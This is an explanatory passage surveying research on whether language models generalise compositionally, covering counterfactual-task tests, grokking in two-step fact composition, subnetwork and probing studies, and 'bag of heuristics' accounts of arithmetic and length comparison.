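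Addition is a simple example. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. Seven plus two is therefore 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is also 10, which gives 100. Someone who understands carrying can do this after a short explanation. Remembering the answer 89 doesn't help, because base nine has no digit 9.

Wu and others tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with changed assumptions. The models did substantially worse than on the usual versions, though mostly better than chance. The researchers also checked comprehension with an easy question about the new convention. For base nine, this might be "Which number follows 8?" GPT-4 usually passed, so its lower scores did not come simply from misunderstanding the instructions. According to the survey, the models had some abstract skill but often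 relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer well.

A drop of this kind shows that the model doesn't apply one general procedure equally well under every convention, but it doesn't show that the model merely recites answers under the usual one. A child who adds fluently in base ten and makes mistakes in base nine still knows how to add. The changed task may also be harder for everyone, because it requires more steps or suppressing a habit. And a model may show no drop because it has seen many examples of both versions in training, which is likely for base sixteen because programmers use it often.

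A human baseline helps to separate these cases. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter puzzles, such as what "ijk" becomes if "abc" becomes "abd", first with the normal alphabet and then with scrambled ones. People continued to do well, while the models' scores fell sharply. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which those models did badly for separate reasons. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it performed at about the human level. The drop in scores therefore did not show that GPT-4 lacked the idea of "the next letter".

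A similar dispute about reasoning models followed in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, reported that these models failed completely on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles had enough pieces, although the rules were the same at every size. Critics pointed out that a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full solution for 15 disks has at least 32,767, more than the models had room to write. Failing to write out a list that long does not show whether a model has learned the rule for producing it. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test also had no solution, so failing them is no evidence about reasoning.

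The models in these disputes are far less capable than today's. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found that a network's score depended on which colour they held out. Their experiment avoids one of the objections, because renaming a colour does not make a task longer or harder. But the network was tiny, and they did not test people on the same queries.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have been recalling a finished answer, because the problem was still open. This success does not show that the model behaves uniformly on trivially related inputs, such as two slightly different wordings of an easy question.

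Uniformity has to be tested separately, by scoring related inputs together. Román Jaimes took SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a strong cue and had an LLM make a small change to each premise that changed the right label. For example, for the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the edited premise puts the boys' trampoline inside. The cue is the same in both versions, so a model that relies on it will get at least one of them wrong. ELECTRA-Small, which scored 89.4% on SNLI, got both versions right in 63.5% of cases. After further training on a mix of similarly edited pairs and ordinary ones, it got both right in 81.0% of cases and scored 88.4% on SNLI. The extra training covered the same cues as the test, so the improvement may not extend to other cues. Similarly, BERT's perfect score after training on the HANS templates did not extend to every withheld construction.

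## What a model's internal workings can add

A model with a perfect test score may still fail when the test is varied, but researchers who know how it arrives at its answers may be able to predict such failures. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why related abilities occur together, and looking inside a model may also provide one.

### Behaviour and representation

A model behaves compositionally if its answers to complex inputs follow from the inputs' parts and the rules for combining them. Its representations are compositional if the vector it computes for "jump twice" depends in a regular way on the vectors for "jump" and "twice". Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, mention a debate over whether behavioural tests are enough to assess compositionality, and cite a 2024 survey by Kate McCurdy and others.

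Ram, Klinger and Gray (2024), in *What makes Models Compositional?*, define a compositional function by the steps it takes. For the command "walk left twice", these could be

f = h(g(g(e(walk), e(left)), e(twice))).

Here e turns each word into a vector, g combines two vectors into a new one, and h turns the last vector into an answer. A graph specifies which vectors g combines, and in what order. The definition fits any function, because the graph can feed every word straight into one final step. Calling a model compositional therefore means little until we know which steps it takes and whether it reuses them. If it uses the same g everywhere, it can apply what it learns from "walk left" to other commands.

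### Methods

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called the hidden state, for every token, and the last layer's hidden states determine the model's predictions. Researchers use several methods to study the hidden states from earlier layers.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | train a simple classifier to predict a property from hidden states | the states contain the information, whether or not the model uses it |
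| Logit lens | apply the model's own output step to an earlier state | the state already points towards a certain word |
| Causal intervention | replace or remove part of a state and run the rest of the model | the model's answer depends on that part |
| Circuit analysis | search for a small set of components that can do the task without the others | those components are enough for the inputs tested |

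In an intervention on arithmetic, for example, researchers could run a model on "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", recording its internal states for the second prompt. They would then run the first prompt again, replacing one of its states with the corresponding recorded one. If the answer moves from 158 towards 38, the model uses information in that state.

### Facts in two steps

If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied whether a transformer can make this inference internally, without writing down the bridge. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer network on all 40,000 single facts. They also trained it on two-step facts built from only 95% of the single facts.

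The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right when they used the 95% of facts it had also seen combined in training. After roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". On combinations of the other 5% of facts, which it had seen only singly, the network still scored zero after 2 million steps.

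Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and interventions to trace how the fully trained network worked. Its lower layers used the first fact to find the bridge, and its upper layers used the bridge to look up the second fact. The link from the bridge to the answer was very weak when the network had just fitted its data, so at that stage it had probably memorised most of the two-step facts whole.

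They explain the change by how much each solution has to store. In one run, the training data had 7.2 two-step facts for every one-step fact in the 95%. Memorising everything meant storing about 314,000 facts, while looking up two facts in turn requires at most two copies of each one-step fact, or 80,000. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty made the change come sooner.

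The same circuit explains the zero score. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up. Training doesn't reward the network for storing that copy if the fact never serves as the second step. Wang and colleagues found the right bridge in its usual place even on questions the network failed, so a probe for the bridge would have made the network seem more capable than it was.

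The network did succeed with held-out facts on another task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age. There it looked up both facts in parallel in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each. Test scores alone would have shown that the network was systematic on only one of the two tasks, but not why. The explanation also suggests letting upper and lower layers share weights, which did improve results on held-out facts.

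### The same scores from different circuits

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with shared weights on a world of the same size. A network trained on the original kind of data fitted its examples after about 100,000 steps. It took another 200,000 steps to start consistently finding the bridge for held-out facts, and its answers became stable only after a million.

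They then added two-step examples that included the held-out facts. When these facts appeared in both positions, the network found the bridge and answered correctly within 300,000 steps, so the circuit does not require a long delay. When they appeared only as the second step, the network again learned to answer the test questions after a delay, but the logit lens did not show the right bridge in the network's middle layers. He and colleagues call such networks "fake grokked".

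To see whether the difference mattered, they taught the networks 2,000 new facts. Networks with the circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step. When the second step needed a new fact, they found the right bridge but failed to give the answer. The fake grokked networks memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. Examining the networks' internal workings had therefore revealed a difference that was missing from their earlier test scores, which were about equal.

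Even the networks with the circuit had not learned a rule that applied to every fact they had stored. The evidence about the fake grokked networks is also less certain, because the logit lens can miss a bridge that a network represents in an unusual form.

#### Changing the network to test the explanation

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested more precisely what a network needs for the second step. They divided 1,000 entities into two groups and trained networks on single facts about both groups, but on two-step sentences about only one. On two-step questions about the other group, neither a standard transformer nor one that runs the same layers twice ever scored above 1.2%.

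They then designed Baton, which also runs its layers twice but turns the result of the first pass into an ordinary word vector before the second. When the only training target was the final word of each fact, two of its three versions got 98% to 100% of these questions right. Zhang and Chen proposed that success depends on three conditions:

- Both steps use the computation that answers questions about single facts.
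- The bridge enters the second step as a word vector, as it would in a sentence about a single fact.
- In the second pass, the network cannot simply copy an answer from the first.

One version of Baton scored zero when it had to predict every word, as language models do. This training made it predict the next word of the sentence at the point where it should have worked out the bridge. When Zhang and Chen removed only that target, the network's peak score rose to between 81% and 98%. In another test, they passed on a raw internal state instead of a word vector, and the result matched their prediction.

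After the target was gone, accuracy peaked and then fell to between 1% and 13%. The best version trained on every word reached an average peak of 78% and ended between 14% and 86%, depending on the run. During the decline it could still recall both facts, and the errors arose in the second step. Zhang and Chen also found a decline when they changed how the network represents word positions, and their three conditions do not explain it.

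Larger models have trouble with similar questions even when the prompt contains the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and one question. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, although the largest transformers reached about 50% when there was no other text around the facts. These models had to answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can first name the person who links the two facts and then answer a one-step question. The result is therefore only weak evidence about what today's strongest models can do when they write out their reasoning.

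### Grammar in part of a network

Kumon and Yanaka looked for a compositional solution inside small transformers trained on 80,000 sentences. Some of the transformers translated the sentences into Japanese, and others turned them into logical forms. As in COGS, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects in training, and in one test they modified subjects. In another test they modified indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat").

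The researchers suspected that part of each network might generalise better than the whole. To look for such a part, they used some sentences of the new kind to learn which weights to switch off, then tested the remaining part on other sentences of that kind.

| Sentences | Network | Translation | Logical forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | whole | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Phrase in indirect object | whole | 47.0% | 55.3% |
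| | selected part | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phrase in subject | whole | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| | selected part | 57.0% | 12.4% |

The higher scores suggest that the networks contained much of what the task requires but that other weights interfered. They do not show that the original training was enough to handle the held-out structure, because the search used that structure.

Kumon and Yanaka then removed grammatical information from the hidden states so that a simple classifier could no longer recover it. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end cut the accuracy of the selected parts to almost zero. They reasoned that if a part handled indirect objects compositionally, removing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects should also cut its accuracy to zero, but accuracy fell much less. They concluded that these parts combined grammar with some non-compositional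 method, which the translation networks had acquired early in training.

Two checks make it less likely that the removal itself was at fault. Afterwards, classifiers recovered all of a sentence's removed labels in at most 9.7% of cases, and usually in none. Word-by-word translation, which needs no grammar, stayed almost as accurate as before.

### Structured representations without systematic behaviour

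Montague's equation requires the meaning of a whole to follow from the meanings of its parts. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, apply the same requirement to hidden states. Let Φ(e) be the network's vector for an expression e. Their homomorphism error is the average distance between

Φ(e₁ combined with e₂) and Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂),

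where ⋆ is a simple function that they train to predict the vector for the whole. (A homomorphism is a map that preserves structure.) A low error means that the vectors combine in a regular way.

An and Du trained small transformers on commands similar to those in SCAN, inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As they added more of these words, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer new commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

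That is a close fit, but the difference is only five points, and the inserted words could have affected the error and the accuracy separately. Even when the error was lowest, the networks got more than half of the new commands wrong, so regular representations were not enough for systematic behaviour.

In a further experiment, An and Du penalised the error during training, and accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023). It is unclear whether more compositional representations caused the improvement. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for its two words. If the word vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 4), the vector for the phrase is (1, 2), whatever the network has learned about repetition. The trained function receives both word vectors in this experiment, so it could reach a perfect result just by averaging them.

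A similar contrast appears in pretrained models. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares the answers and hidden states of twelve open models. One task, PLANE, requires a model to recognise that a red car is a red vehicle but that a small elephant is not a small animal. Probes of the hidden states did better than chance throughout, while the models' answers varied greatly. On AddOne, where a model must judge whether adding an adjective preserves an entailment, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 78.0, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 18.0.

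Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional information but do not consistently use it. The comparison is uneven, though, because the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not. Five of the twelve models also score exactly 33.33 on PLANE. The score is an average of each label's F1, which combines the label's precision with the share of its cases found. If two labels are equally common, a model that always gives the same one gets an F1 of 2/3 for that label and 0 for the other, which averages 33.33. Those five models probably gave one answer to everything, so their scores may reflect the prompts more than how the models handle adjectives. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between the hidden states and the answers.

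### Correct answers from many heuristics

A model can also behave well using a mechanism that does not resemble the intended rule. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four LLMs, including Llama3-8B, add, subtract, multiply and divide. By replacing activations, they found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it normally solves. In the middle and later layers, about 1.5% of the neurons were enough. A neuron here is a single number that controls how strongly a layer adds a certain vector to the hidden state.

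Most of the important neurons each responded to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one was active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 155 to 165, only 158 has its score raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics".

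They tested this explanation by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fitted its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Switching off neurons for several heuristics that applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number for heuristics that did not apply. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also reports that switching off arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

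The models in this study read each number up to a limit (1,000 for Llama3-8B) as a single token, so they could not simply line up the digits as people do on paper. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

#### Comparing lengths

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found a similar patchwork when they asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

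(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, this margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The number is larger in 110 cm but the unit is larger in 1.2 m, and the models made most of their mistakes when these two cues nearly cancelled out.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B, a small open model, preferred one of two lengths over the other. In close comparisons, the exact difference between the lengths explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. Intervening on the parts of the hidden states that matched the number and unit differences also shifted the model's answers more effectively than interventions based on the other explanations they tested.

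#### Whether enough heuristics amount to the rule

The rule for comparing lengths is a sum of two differences, so heuristics can approximate it more and more closely. Suppose a model rounds each difference to the nearest multiple of w and adds the results. Each rounding error is at most w/2, so the sum is off by at most w, and the answer can be wrong only if the true margin is no larger than w. A smaller w makes such mistakes rarer. A test with few close comparisons would not distinguish heuristics with a small w from the rule.

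Within a fixed range, enough exact heuristics can give every correct answer and so match the behaviour of the rule. For whole numbers from 0 to 999, they only need to identify the hundreds, the tens and the last digit of the result. The same heuristics may not work for larger numbers, whereas the method taught in school uses the same steps for numbers of any length. Any one heuristic could also be missing, like an entry in a lookup table, so a set of heuristics does not explain why a model with some of the abilities should have all of them.

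### Whether researchers find only what they look for

Nikankin and colleagues admit that researchers "often impose human abstractions onto models". They drew up their own categories of heuristic by looking at activation patterns, and a program assigned a neuron to a category if the match exceeded a threshold of 0.6. The program classified 91% of the most important neurons, but another set of categories might have fitted them equally well. The problem of several rules fitting the same data therefore also arises when researchers interpret a model's internal workings.

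The best reply is that an intervention tests a prediction that can fail. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to make mistakes where too few heuristics applied, but found that, on average, more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. The model seemed to make mistakes because the heuristics gave the correct answer too little support. Similarly, Kumon and Yanaka expected accuracy to fall to zero if their networks were compositional, but it did not.

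The failed prediction in Kumon and Yanaka's experiment counts against one way of using grammar, but perhaps not against every compositional way. They removed information about phrases in one grammatical position. A network that treated all noun phrases alike might work without that information, and it would arguably be more compositional than the mechanism they were testing for.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes judging an interpretation by whether it predicts a model's behaviour on new inputs, even if it does not identify the cause of that behaviour. The paper compares many trained models on a bracket-matching task and on turning English statements into questions. Attention patterns that tracked violations of a rule predicted which models would generalise hierarchically, even where interventions suggested that these patterns worked against such generalisation.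 Such patterns can help in choosing between models, but their link to generalisation is only a correlation and may not hold for models trained differently.
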